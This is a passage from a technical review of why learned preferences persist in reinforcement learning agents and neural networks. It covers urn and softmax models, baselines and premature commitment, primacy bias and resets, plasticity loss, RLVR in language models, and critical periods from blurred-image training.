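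How long A's head start lasts also depends on how many choices the agent makes for itself. Suppose that after the ten forced rewards the developer decides a fraction $f$ of the draws and splits them evenly between A and B. As the number of balls $N$ grows, the expected distance of A's share from one half shrinks roughly as $N^{-f}$. When the urn holds 1,200 balls, A's expected share is still 0.92 if the agent makes every choice, but about 0.76 if the developer makes a tenth of them and 0.54 if the developer makes half.

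### When the other option pays more

Equal rewards give an agent no reason to change, so a test of lock-in needs the other option to pay more.

The urn avoids lock-in in the long run. *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning* (Beggs, 2005) analyses an urn-like rule that the economists Erev and Roth had used to model people's behaviour in games. *Wisdom of Crowds vs. Groupthink* (Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks, 2010) summarises Beggs's result as showing that an isolated learner who follows this rule will find an optimal action. But this can take a very long time. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the rate for an urn that gains a ball only when a choice succeeds. If B succeeds 60% of the time and A 50%, the chance of choosing A at trial $n$ falls as $n^{-1/6}$, so halving it takes 64 times as many trials.

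With a constant step the agent may never recover. Let $x$ be its current chance of choosing the better option, and $w$ the success rate of the worse one. Lamberton and colleagues proved that the probability of settling on the worse option forever is at least

$$(1-x)^{1/(w\gamma)}$$

The bound is 82% for $w = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $x = 0.01$. Reducing the step to $\gamma = 0.01$ lowers it to 13%. From an even start with $\gamma = 0.1$, it is about one in a million.

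The difference between the two rules comes down to how quickly the agent stops trying the alternative. The chance that a fresh urn produces $n$ A draws in a row is

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{3}{4}\cdots\frac{n}{n+1} = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

which goes to zero, so B is certain to turn up eventually. An agent with a constant step of one half chooses A with probability 1/2, then 3/4, then 7/8, and so on. That product never falls below 0.28, so in more than a quarter of runs the agent never tries B at all. Hopkins and Posch (2003), in *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning*, explain that some earlier convergence proofs failed at exactly this point. They relied on random variation to shake the learner loose, but the theorem they used does not apply where an agent takes only one action.

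### A softmax policy

A neural network usually turns its scores into probabilities with a softmax function. With two options, the network has a preference for each, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, and chooses B with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}, \qquad g = \theta_B - \theta_A$$

Let $\Delta$ be the reward for B minus the reward for A. The expected reward is then the reward for A plus $p\Delta$. If the agent follows the exact gradient of this quantity with step size $\alpha$, the gap between its preferences changes at the rate

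$$\frac{dg}{dt} = 2\alpha\,\Delta\,p(1-p)$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0099 at $p = 0.01$. So if B becomes the better option when the agent chooses it once in a hundred times, learning starts about 25 times slower than from an even start. Integrating the equation gives the time the agent needs to get from a starting probability $p_0$ to an even chance:

$$T = \frac{1}{2\alpha\Delta}\left[\frac{1-p_0}{p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0} - \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right]$$

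When $p_0$ is small the first term dominates, and the escape time grows roughly as $1/p_0$.

This slowness delays a change in preference but does not prevent it. The equation treats both options alike, so if rewards for A took the agent from $p = 0.5$ down to 0.01, an equal and opposite reward difference brings it back to 0.5 in the same time. A fresh agent would go from 0.5 to 0.99 in that time. With a tenth of the reward difference, the return to 0.5 takes ten times as long. The old preference therefore outlasts the second stage only if that stage is too short or its reward difference too small.

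A third option can make the wait much longer. Each preference changes at a rate equal to the option's probability times its advantage. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) gives an example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, in which the agent initially chooses these options 1%, 5% and 94% of the time. Its average reward is 0.149, so the preference for the best option grows at $0.01 \times 0.851 = 0.0085$ and the preference for the second-best at $0.05 \times 0.751 = 0.038$. The second preference grows faster because the agent already chose that option more often, and the agent needed more than 7,000 updates to escape.

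Bad options make such a trap harder to escape. Once the agent mostly chooses the second-best option, occasionally choosing the worst one lowers its average reward. The second-best option then looks better than average, which strengthens it further. In this example, the best option gains on the second-best only if the agent chooses the best option at least four times as often as the worst.

### Reward and demonstration

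Reward teaches the agent about B only when it chooses B, whereas a demonstration shows it B directly. Training an agent to imitate B means raising $\log p$, and the gap then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = 2\alpha(1-p)$$

Imitation is fastest when B is rarest. The reward rule pushes in the same direction, but $p\Delta$ times as strongly, so at $p = 0.01$ and $\Delta = 1$ imitation is initially 100 times faster. The table shows how long each method takes to raise the probability of B to 50%, with $\Delta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$.

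| Starting chance of B | Reward on own choices | Demonstrations of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.3 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 108 | 5.6 |
| 0.001 | 1,013 | 7.9 |

Each tenfold drop in the agent's starting chance of choosing B adds about 2.3 units of training time under demonstration but multiplies the time under reward by eight or nine. Demonstrations can therefore change an entrenched preference that reward on the agent's own choices leaves in place. A developer could also demonstrate B until the agent chooses it fairly often, then return to reward.

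Supervised fine-tuning is imitation of this kind. But imitation strengthens B whether or not B is better, so it can also create a preference that is hard to undo with reward. Mei and Osband deliberately created such a preference in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They first trained it to give the same wrong digit for every image, for between 1 and 10,000 steps, then rewarded it for correct answers over another 10,000 steps. Across 100 runs for each setting, the longer the wrong training had lasted, the more errors the network made at the end. Because the second stage had a fixed length, the experiment shows that recovery was slow, but not whether any network was permanently stuck.

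### Committing too early

The exact gradient averages over all the choices an agent might make, but a real agent learns only from those it makes. At $p = 0.01$, it has a 37% chance of never trying B in 100 choices.

How the agent changes in the meantime depends on the baseline, a reference level that the learning rule subtracts from each reward. Suppose A gives a reward of 1 and B gives a reward of 2. Without a baseline, each choice of A makes A more likely because its reward is positive, even though B is better. The rare but larger updates from B outweigh this on average, but an agent that doesn't try B soon enough becomes even less likely to try it. If the rule subtracts the agent's average reward, as the advantage does, choosing A has almost no effect, so the agent stays near $p = 0.01$ until it tries B.

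*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) calls the first pattern committal behaviour and tests it with natural policy gradient, a variant that takes larger steps for rarely chosen options. One option gave a reward of 1 and the other gave nothing, but with a baseline of −1, even the worthless option counted as a gain. In 100 runs of 200 steps, 5% got stuck on the worthless option with the smallest of three step sizes, 14% with the middle one and 22% with the largest.

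A similar pattern appeared in a small grid of four rooms, where an agent had to pass goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 to reach one worth 1. Agents with low baselines became predictable sooner and tended to get stuck on worse routes. Those with the lowest baseline reached no goal within the time limit. Agents with higher baselines earned better rewards but never fully settled on the best route.

Researchers usually choose baselines to make updates less noisy, but Chung and colleagues proved that the least noisy baseline can lead an agent to commit permanently to a worse option. In their three-option example, a noisier baseline set between the best and second-best rewards always led to the best option, but a developer would have to know those rewards in advance to set it. The agent's own average reward is a more practical baseline, and *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows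 that using it can ensure that natural policy gradient finds the best policy.

In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) studied how quickly an agent's chance of trying other actions would shrink if it kept choosing the same one forever. Under the plain softmax rule, that chance shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, slowly enough that the agent is certain to try another action eventually, as with the urn. Under natural policy gradient without a suitable baseline, it shrinks exponentially, and the agent may lock onto a worse action. They proved that every method in a broad class either converges slowly or carries some risk of permanent failure, unless it has outside information about which action is best. Their proof assumes rewards without noise, so the difficulty comes entirely from the agent choosing its own data.

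They suggest this explains why popular algorithms related to natural policy gradient, such as PPO, can give very different results with different random seeds. This variation also makes repeated runs useful. If 22% of runs get stuck, the chance that five independent runs all get stuck is about 0.05%.

### The hot stove effect

Noisy rewards add another way for an agent to neglect a good option. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called it the hot stove effect. Someone who has a bad first experience with an option tends to avoid it, so they never find out whether the experience was typical. Learners keep trying options that seem good, so they correct overestimates but often leave underestimates uncorrected.

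A learner can form a biased estimate of an option even if it only samples the option less after bad results, rather than avoiding it completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who twice tries an option whose payoffs have a true mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If the first two payoffs average above zero, the learner tries it ten more times, and otherwise only once more. A first average of +1 then shrinks to an expected 1/6, because ten new results dilute it, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3. Across all learners, the final estimate averages −0.141, and about 59% of learners end up with a negative estimate. The bias disappears as samples accumulate.

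Because of this asymmetry, a mistaken early aversion may last much longer than a mistaken early liking. An agent that wrongly came to like diamonds keeps visiting them and can learn that they give little reward, while an agent whose first few rubies happened to give little reward rarely visits rubies again. Denrell and March found the bias to be strongest against risky and unfamiliar options, and a reward source introduced late in training is necessarily unfamiliar. Slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, but it also makes the agent more likely to persist with options that really are bad.

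### Exploration and penalties

Forcing the agent to explore addresses the cause directly. Chung and colleagues proved that natural policy gradient finds the best option if the agent samples every option often enough and the algorithm reweights each update to correct for the forced choices. The minimum probability of choosing each option may fall over time, but only more slowly than $1/\sqrt{t}$.

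For the plain softmax rule, this correction restores the factor $p(1-p)$ on average, so exploration makes the agent less likely to miss B but doesn't speed up its escape on average. Without the correction, exploration does speed up the escape. If the agent alone would choose B 1% of the time and the developer raises that to 5%, with the average reward as the baseline, learning starts about five times faster.

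Another common method adds an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping choices random. With a bonus of weight $\tau$, the gap between the two preferences settles at $\Delta/\tau$. For $\Delta = 1$ and $\tau = 0.25$, an agent that prefers A still chooses B about 1.8% of the time, and the first stage can't reduce that rate further. However, the agent also never settles completely on the better option.

A penalty for choosing A has a different advantage, because the agent encounters it without having to find B first. If A gives a reward of $-1$, B gives 0 and there is no baseline, every choice of A makes A less likely. Each update is small when the agent is nearly certain to choose A, so the average speed is still proportional to $p(1-p)$. The penalty makes escape more reliable, but only a larger penalty makes it faster. Subtracting the average reward removes most of this advantage, because the average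 already includes the penalty when the agent nearly always chooses A.

### Shared representations

In the two-option model, each option has its own preference, and what the agent learns in one situation has no effect in others. Neural networks share parameters between situations, which can make an escape much shorter. For instance, the maze agents drawn to red things started with far more than a 1% chance of reaching a red cross.

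Sharing a parameter across situations can also make an agent apply a lesson where it doesn't hold. Mei and Osband describe an agent with a single parameter that sets the probability of the same action in two equally common situations. The action's reward is 10 in one situation and −100 in the other, an average of −45. Policy gradient therefore drives the action's probability to zero in both, including the one where it was right.

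A value steers an agent across many situations, so it depends on what the agent learns in one situation affecting what it does in others. The model can estimate how long the agent will keep walking to diamonds in one kind of maze after rubies start giving more reward, but it can't predict whether a few demonstrations of walking to rubies there would change what the agent pursues in other mazes.

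## Primacy bias in deep reinforcement learning

An agent that learns from its own choices can get stuck because it stops collecting the experience it needs, but it can also get stuck with that experience already in memory. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) showed that a network that trains too heavily on its first few experiences may overfit to them and fail to learn from later ones. The paper calls this primacy bias, a term from psychology for people's tendency to generalise from the first few facts they hear and pay less attention to the rest.

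### Heavy priming

Many of the experiments use soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm with two kinds of network. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from an action. Both train from a replay buffer, normally with one update for each step the agent takes in its environment.

Nikishin and colleagues used SAC to teach a simulated four-legged robot to run. They let the agent collect 100 transitions, updated it 100,000 times on those alone, and then returned to normal training. After nearly a million new transitions, the agent had not recovered. They repeated the test with a penalty on large weights, a standard remedy for overfitting, but none of the eleven strengths they tried helped.

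"The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning" acknowledges that nobody would train an agent this way in practice. But an SAC agent also performed poorly on the same task with a much milder excess, nine updates per step instead of one.

### A fresh agent with the old data

That agent might have failed because it had collected poor data, or because it couldn't learn from the data it had. To find out which, Nikishin and colleagues gave its replay buffer to a new agent with the same settings and newly initialised networks. The new agent improved rapidly and came close to the best possible performance.

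The agent in Nikishin's experiment therefore failed to learn from useful data already in its buffer, which makes primacy bias a different mechanism from self-steered experience. An agent that has stopped visiting rubies has few ruby rewards in its buffer, so even a fresh network could learn little about rubies from it. Nikishin and colleagues saw the same failure to learn in a task where an agent must swing a pole upright and gets a reward only when it succeeds. One agent made no progress, although it was reaching the goal in about 2% of its attempts.

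The new agent in the transplant also kept acting and collecting data, so the result doesn't show that the old data was enough on its own. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes pairs of identical agents in which one acts and the other only learns from the first one's data. The passive agent generally fails at the task, even though its partner learns it from the same data. After 100 million steps, the two preferred different actions in more than 75% of situations, on average across 57 Atari games. The new agent may therefore have needed its own experience to correct its mistakes. But the failing agent could also act and had the same buffer, so the difference between them still comes from the state of their networks.

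### Resets and the replay ratio

If the data is good but the network is not, a developer can replace the network. Nikishin and colleagues periodically gave some or all of an agent's layers new random weights but kept the replay buffer. They tried this with SAC, with DrQ, which learns robot control from images, and with SPR, which plays Atari games.

| Algorithm | Tasks | New random weights for | Score without resets | Score with resets |
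|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 26 Atari games | last of 5 layers, every 20,000 steps | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | 10 control tasks | all layers, every 200,000 steps | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | 19 control tasks | last 3 of 7 layers, every 200,000 steps | 569 | 762 |

The scores are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results. For SPR, 0 corresponds to random play and 1 to human play. The effect of resets varied a lot between tasks. In the game Up N Down, resets raised SPR's average score from about 8,900 to 60,200, while in Pong they lowered it from 2.1 to −9.0.

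Performance drops after each reset but can recover within a few thousand steps, because the new layers train on everything in the buffer. When the researchers emptied the buffer as well, the agent had to learn almost from scratch. Resetting the layers to their initial weights worked about as well as giving them new random weights, so the damage must have come from training and not from an unlucky starting point.

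How much resets help depends on the replay ratio, the number of updates for each step in the environment. A high ratio gets more learning out of each experience, which matters when experience is expensive, but it also means that the agent trains many times on a small early buffer. These are SAC's scores at different ratios:

| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
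| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

At the ordinary ratio of one update per step, resets did not help and may have hurt. This kind of primacy bias appears when an agent makes many updates on very little data, so we should not expect it in every trained agent.

Replay also gives early experience more weight in total. At any moment the algorithm is equally likely to pick any stored transition, but it has had more chances to pick the older ones. Kang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control*, calculated that after $N$ steps the algorithm has sampled the transition from step $t$ about $\beta \ln(N/t)$ times, where $\beta$ is the number of samples it takes per step. After a million steps, it has used the 1,000th transition about ten times as often as the 500,000th.

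They argue that resets cannot remove this imbalance. That is true over the whole run, but a network reset at step 800,000 has trained only on samples drawn since then. By step one million, it has used each transition from before the reset about equally often, and only about twice as often as one from step 900,000. Still, in a small experiment by Kang and colleagues, the errors of an agent with resets on recent transitions grew during training. They then sampled old transitions less often and added new layers to the critic during training. Together, these changes raised the final score by 53% on a walking humanoid and 27% on a running cheetah, compared with resets alone.

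### Diverging value estimates

In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) found that primed critics were badly wrong even about the data they had trained on, which a network that had only overfitted should get right. They collected 1,000 transitions from a task in which a robot finger spins an object, then primed SAC agents on them with 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates. Rewards in this task lie between 0 and 1, and the critic discounts future reward by 1% per step, so the true value of an action cannot exceed 100. But during priming, the critic's estimates kept climbing until they diverged.

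The likely cause is the way a critic learns. For an action that earned reward $r$ and led to situation $s'$, the critic moves its estimate towards

$$r + 0.99\, Q(s', a')$$

where $a'$ is the action the current actor would take next and $Q(s', a')$ is the critic's own estimate for it. The buffer may contain no example of $a'$, so if that estimate is too high, nothing corrects it. The actor learns to prefer actions with high estimates, which makes such errors more likely to enter the formula, and the critic then passes them on to the actions that are in the buffer. Adam, the usual optimiser, seems to amplify the process because it scales each update using a running record of past ones. When the researchers made the actor stay close to recorded actions during priming, the estimates diverged much less. In one version of the network, replacing Adam with a simpler optimiser stopped the divergence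 almost completely.

Hussing and colleagues then rescaled the critic's internal features so that they always had length one. With this change, an agent began to learn immediately even after 100,000 priming updates. Without it, many primed agents still learned, but only after a long time. This seems to contradict Nikishin's finding that priming did permanent damage, but Hussing's agents had an easier task and ten times as much data during priming. Some of them did stay stuck, possibly because their features had collapsed into very few dimensions.

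Divergence can also happen later in training. When a simulated humanoid was learning to run with 32 updates per step, the estimates diverged at arbitrary points in training. Hussing and colleagues suspect that how well an agent's experience covers the possible situations and actions matters, rather than how much experience it has. If they are right, early experience does harm mainly because it covers so few situations and actions, and its timing matters less than the name "primacy bias" suggests.

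On a standard set of control tasks, agents with rescaled features and eight updates per step did about as well as ordinary agents with resets and 32 updates. But at 32 updates, resets also improved the agents with rescaled features, so divergence must not have been the only problem. On a set of tasks with a simulated dog, agents with resets alone did no better than chance. A reset only helps if the agent has already found some useful experience.

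Later work supports both explanations under different conditions. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained SAC agents on three control tasks with varying amounts of noise. The networks lost the ability to learn mostly early in training, but in the hardest noisy settings unstable value estimates were the main cause of failure. Why resets work is still unclear, according to *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (2025).

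### Loss of plasticity

Both explanations belong to research on loss of plasticity, a general decline in learning that can be mistaken for lock-in. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, distinguish it from primacy bias. A network that has lost plasticity struggles to reduce its error even on new training data. In primacy bias, as they use the term, early data makes the network generalise worse on later tasks. Their usage is broader than Nikishin's and also covers the effects of early deficits in supervised training.

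Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, showed how severe the loss can be. They trained image classifiers on a long series of tasks, each requiring the network to distinguish two kinds of object, such as cats and houses. The networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did little or no better than a simple linear model, even though the tasks had not become harder.

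The same researchers trained a simulated ant to walk with PPO, an on-policy algorithm. The ant improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse. After 20 million steps it was failing every episode, although the task and reward had not changed. PPO has no long-term replay buffer, so repeated training on the oldest transitions cannot explain the decline. A penalty on large weights mostly preserved the ant's ability to learn, but the same kind of penalty did not help Nikishin's primed agents. This suggests that heavy priming and long training damage networks in different ways.

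Dohare and colleagues also found a more direct remedy, continual backpropagation, which keeps giving new random weights to a tiny fraction of the network's least-used units so that some units are always available for new features. Unlike Nikishin's resets, it leaves most of what the network has learned in place.

Nobody has found a single cause of plasticity loss. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) tested several candidates, including the size of the weights and the number of inactive units. Higher values of each were associated with better learning on some tasks and worse learning on others. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) concludes that several independent mechanisms are at work, so a remedy for one may leave the others in place.

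Lyle and colleagues study how large updates are relative to the weights. Weights tend to grow during training, and in many networks an update of a given size then changes the output less. With Adam, doubling the overall size of the weights roughly halves the effective learning rate. A network in this state, which the researchers call the lazy regime, can fit new data by recombining its existing features, but it hardly changes the features themselves. They found that temporarily raising the effective learning rate made networks rebuild their features and generalise better, in both image classification and reinforcement learning.

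Language models lose plasticity too, at least small ones. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, and regularly tested how quickly a copy could learn Vietnamese. At first, this training helped most of the models learn Vietnamese, but eventually it began to slow all of them down. Larger models reached this point later. The three smallest of the eight sizes also lost plasticity when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause.

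Their fitted curve predicts that a model with a billion parameters would start to lose plasticity after about 1.8 trillion tokens. Extending the curve to the 32-billion-parameter *Olmo 3* model gives about 30 trillion tokens, five times as many as it was pretrained on. This is a rough guess, since *Olmo 3* is a hundred times larger than any model they tested. But if it is even roughly right, a general inability to learn is probably not the reason a value survives post-training in such a model.

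*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that loss of plasticity is milder when tasks change gradually than when they switch abruptly, as they do in most experiments. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, report that the amount of random variation in a PPO agent's actions significantly affects its loss of plasticity. So although the transplant separated a failure to learn from a failure to explore, the two can influence each other.

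Earlier rewards can also make a network learn faster. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) trained pairs of copies of a small language model on a game in which they answered A or B twice in a row. One copy usually got a reward for answering B and then A, and only rarely for anything else. The other copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both copies then learned a similar game with new letters. In all eight pairs, the copy whose rewards had depended on its answers learned faster. On average, it gained about 4 points more than the other copy, where a full reward is worth 100.

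Copies that had received no rewards learned about as fast as the twins, so the difference came mostly from a benefit to the first copy. In a second experiment, Schulz trained both copies on identical answers, and the copy whose rewards followed its answers again learned faster, in all 16 pairs. The advantage was weakest when the new game rewarded the reverse of the old sequence. In a replication with eight new starting models, the advantage in that case was only 0.6 points, and the interval included zero. Every copy had also been practising the reverse sequence in another game, so this was not a clean test of reversal.

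### Language models trained with verifiable rewards

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, apply the idea to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the last stage of *Olmo 3*'s training. They use "early experience" to mean pretraining, and ask whether a model relies too heavily on what it learned before its first reward. Their results therefore don't show whether early rewards matter more than later ones.

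The researchers began with a small image classifier because this let them control the pretraining. The network first learned to recognize handwritten digits from labelled examples in which some digits were much more common than others. In the main experiment, the most common digit appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest. The network then trained on rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They measured its coverage, the share of test images it classified correctly at least once in several attempts.

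Reward training reduced coverage in the pretrained network but not in a network that started from random weights. When most of the reward examples were common digits, the pretrained network mainly got better at digits it already knew. When most were rare digits, coverage rose at first and then fell, because the network began to forget the common ones. The network took longer to learn the rare digits when its pretraining had been more uneven.

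Nguyen and colleagues then examined published language models for signs of the lazy regime. If training has barely changed a model's features, a linear formula should predict its outputs:

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0)$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the parameters before the training stage and $\theta$ for those after it. The error of this approximation, again measured as a KL divergence, was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models trained with verifiable rewards. For two models trained by supervised fine-tuning, it was 12.7 and 17.9.

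The contrast is large, but it does not show that pretraining kept the reward-trained models from changing much. Any smooth network behaves almost linearly when its parameters change only slightly, so a reward stage with small updates would give the same result even if the network could easily have learned new features. The models also differed in their data and training methods.

The researchers' own training runs used a 3-billion-parameter model and a set of mathematics problems. They left out the problems the model could not solve even after reward training, sorted the rest by difficulty, and trained a separate copy on each group. Only the copies trained on easier problems improved much. Those trained on the hardest problems made little progress, even though they trained on nothing else.

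They attribute this to primacy bias, but the same pattern could arise because the agent learns from its own attempts. The algorithm samples 16 answers to each problem and compares their rewards. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, there is an 85% chance that all 16 answers are wrong, in which case it learns nothing from the comparison. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) offers a similar explanation, in which sampling from the current model reinforces success on problems it already solves and interferes with others. The digit experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because uneven pretraining also makes the network less likely to guess a rare digit. Training the pretrained network on labelled examples of rare digits could help distinguish them. If it learned those digits quickly, its features were good enough and the difficulty was finding the right answers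 by trial.

Training on hard problems did, however, better preserve coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in a fixed number of attempts. On a set of olympiad problems, the base model's coverage was 68.8% with 128 attempts. After 512 training steps, it was 69.9% in the copy trained on hard problems, 67.9% in the copy trained on everything and 66.4% in the copy trained on easy ones. Each copy was trained in a single run, so differences of about a point mean little. In a second model, training on hard problems alone lowered coverage less than training on the full set, but coverage still fell from 61.0% to 57.8%.

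When the researchers extended training on hard problems to 2,048 steps, the model solved more and more of the problems that the base model could not, but it forgot how to solve easier ones, and its overall coverage fell. Long enough training on narrow rewards can therefore overwrite skills that a model learned in pretraining.

### Goals and fixed rewards

These studies measure how well an agent earns a reward, and hardly any of them give it a choice between an old goal and a new one. Throughout training, Nikishin's robot is rewarded for running and Dohare's ant for moving forward. A primed agent with a low score might still be attached to some earlier goal, or it might just be bad at running, and we can't tell which from the score. Schulz did change which answers earned a reward, but a preference for one sequence of letters in a simple game is too narrow to count as a value.

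The transplant could help separate these mechanisms in an experiment about goals. Suppose an agent trains with a high replay ratio in mazes where diamonds earn a reward, then moves to mazes where only rubies do, and keeps walking to diamonds. A researcher could train a fresh agent only on the buffer from the second stage. If the fresh agent learns to seek rubies, the old agent had the evidence it needed and failed to learn from it. Failure by the fresh agent would be weaker evidence, because passive learning is itself difficult. The researcher could still check how many ruby rewards the buffer contains. If it contains almost none, the old agent's own choices probably kept it from finding them.

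To show that the old goal itself is the cause, the researcher would also need to check that the old agent can still learn other things, such as opening doors. None of the studies of primacy bias includes this comparison.

Resets would not necessarily remove an unwanted goal either. Nikishin's agents recovered quickly after a reset because the buffer still held their old experience, including the rewards. If a maze agent's buffer still held rewards for reaching diamonds, the reset network would learn to seek diamonds again. To prevent this, the developer would also have to delete those transitions or change their rewards.

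## Critical periods in neural network training

Nikishin's agents did badly because they trained too heavily on very little early experience. An ordinary amount of early training can also do lasting harm to a network if the data is poor. In the 1960s, the biologists Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel found a similar effect in kittens, which permanently lost vision in an eye that was covered early in life. A person who had a cataract in childhood may never see normally with that eye, even after surgery, and the damage is greater the earlier the cataract forms and the longer it remains.

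A critical period is an early phase of training or life in which a temporary deficit causes lasting harm. Biologists usually attribute it to chemical changes that make the brain less adaptable with age. Artificial networks have no such chemistry, so any critical period they show needs another explanation.

### Blurred images

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for critical periods in a network that sorts small colour pictures into ten classes. To imitate a cataract, they shrank each picture from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarged it again, removing fine detail. After a certain number of epochs (passes through the training set), they switched to sharp pictures and trained for another 160 epochs, so every network had the same amount of training on sharp pictures.

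Networks that trained on blurred pictures for more than about 40 to 60 epochs never caught up with a network that had seen only sharp pictures. Their error rates were up to three times as high.

To separate the effect of the blur's timing from that of its length, the researchers also blurred the pictures for 40 epochs starting at different points in training. The harm was greatest when the blur started at around epoch 30, which was early in training but not at the very start, while the network was still improving quickly. Blur late in training had little or no lasting effect.

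The same pattern appeared in other kinds of network, with a different optimiser and with a constant learning rate. Deeper networks suffered more.

Replacing the pictures with random noise did less lasting damage than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that the network learns nothing about real pictures from noise, but wrongly learns from blurred pictures that real ones contain no fine detail.

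### Fisher information

To see what was changing inside the network, the researchers measured how strongly its predictions depended on its connections. Suppose the weights $w$ change by a small amount $\delta w$. The network's predictions then change by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta w^{\top} F\, \delta w$$

measured as a KL divergence. The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information. A connection with high Fisher information strongly affects the predictions, while one with almost none can be removed at little cost. The full matrix is too large to compute, so they used the sum of its diagonal entries:

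$$\operatorname{tr}(F) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_w(y \mid x)}\big[\lVert \nabla_w \log p_w(y \mid x) \rVert^2\big]$$

Here $x$ is a training picture and $y$ is a label drawn from the network's own predictions.

This total rose sharply at first, then fell once accuracy began to level off, even though accuracy kept improving slowly. The network's sensitivity to blur rose and fell at nearly the same times.

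The distribution of Fisher information across layers also changed. A network trained on sharp pictures relied mostly on its middle layers, and one trained on blurred pictures relied more on its higher layers. If the blur ended early, the network partly shifted back to the middle layers. If the blur ended late, the distribution hardly changed, and the first layer never learned to detect fine detail. Achille and colleagues describe this as a loss of "information plasticity". The evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show that the fall in Fisher information ends the critical period.

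### How permanent is the damage?

A simpler possibility is that the updates had become too small to undo the early learning. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the blur experiment and found a similar loss. The learning rate fell by 3% every epoch, so after 140 epochs of blur it was about 1.4% of its starting value. Resetting it when training switched to sharp pictures almost closed the gap.

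The critical period that Achille and colleagues found with a constant learning rate doesn't rule out this explanation. Their constant rate was only a fiftieth of the starting rate in their main experiment, so those networks may also have been changing too slowly to recover. Developers commonly raise the learning rate again when they begin a new stage of training, so some apparently permanent damage might disappear under later training at an ordinary rate.

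Narrower deficits may be harder to fix. When Pawlak degraded the pictures in only half of the classes, the trained network often confused those classes with the others, though its overall accuracy could still be high. He reports that restarting the learning rate helped less in these cases.

Early blur can even appear to help. In *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on heavily blurred pictures and gradually sharpened them. In one network, this raised the error rate on clean pictures from 5.2% to 6.9% but lowered it from 25.0% to 18.8% on pictures with noise, fog and other distortions. They conclude that an early deficit isn't inherently harmful.

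However, the gradual method kept mixing in some blurred pictures until the end of training. In a separate comparison, the error rate on distorted pictures was 24.6% with ordinary training, 17.6% with the gradual method, and 18.0% when a fifth of the pictures were blurred throughout training. Showing the blurred pictures first therefore added very little to the benefit of including them at all.

### Upside-down images and values

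Achille and colleagues also trained networks on upside-down pictures, or with each class given another class's name. Once the pictures or labels were corrected, the networks quickly reached normal accuracy.

An upside-down picture still contains fine edges and textures, so the network can learn to detect them. *Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026), a later study of speech recognition, suggests why this matters. It argues that low-level features are hard to revise because many other parts of the network depend on them. Few parts depend on a high-level category, so the network can change it easily.

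Values rely on high-level concepts. An agent that has to switch from seeking diamonds to seeking rubies still sees the same walls, edges and colours, so the change is more like shuffling labels than removing blur from images. If this comparison holds, an early value should be easy to revise.

But an agent may build plans and habits around a value it acquired early, and changing that value could then be as disruptive as changing an edge detector. The classifiers also had ideal conditions for recovery, since they received correct pictures and labels whatever they predicted, while an agent that learns from its own choices might never visit the rubies.

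The blur result is weak evidence for lock-in too. A network trained on blurred pictures classifies sharp ones badly because it lacks the features to do better, whereas early training on diamonds needn't keep an agent from learning to recognize rubies. These experiments also measured only accuracy, so they could not have detected a preference between two goals the network was equally able to pursue.

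### Competition between two sources

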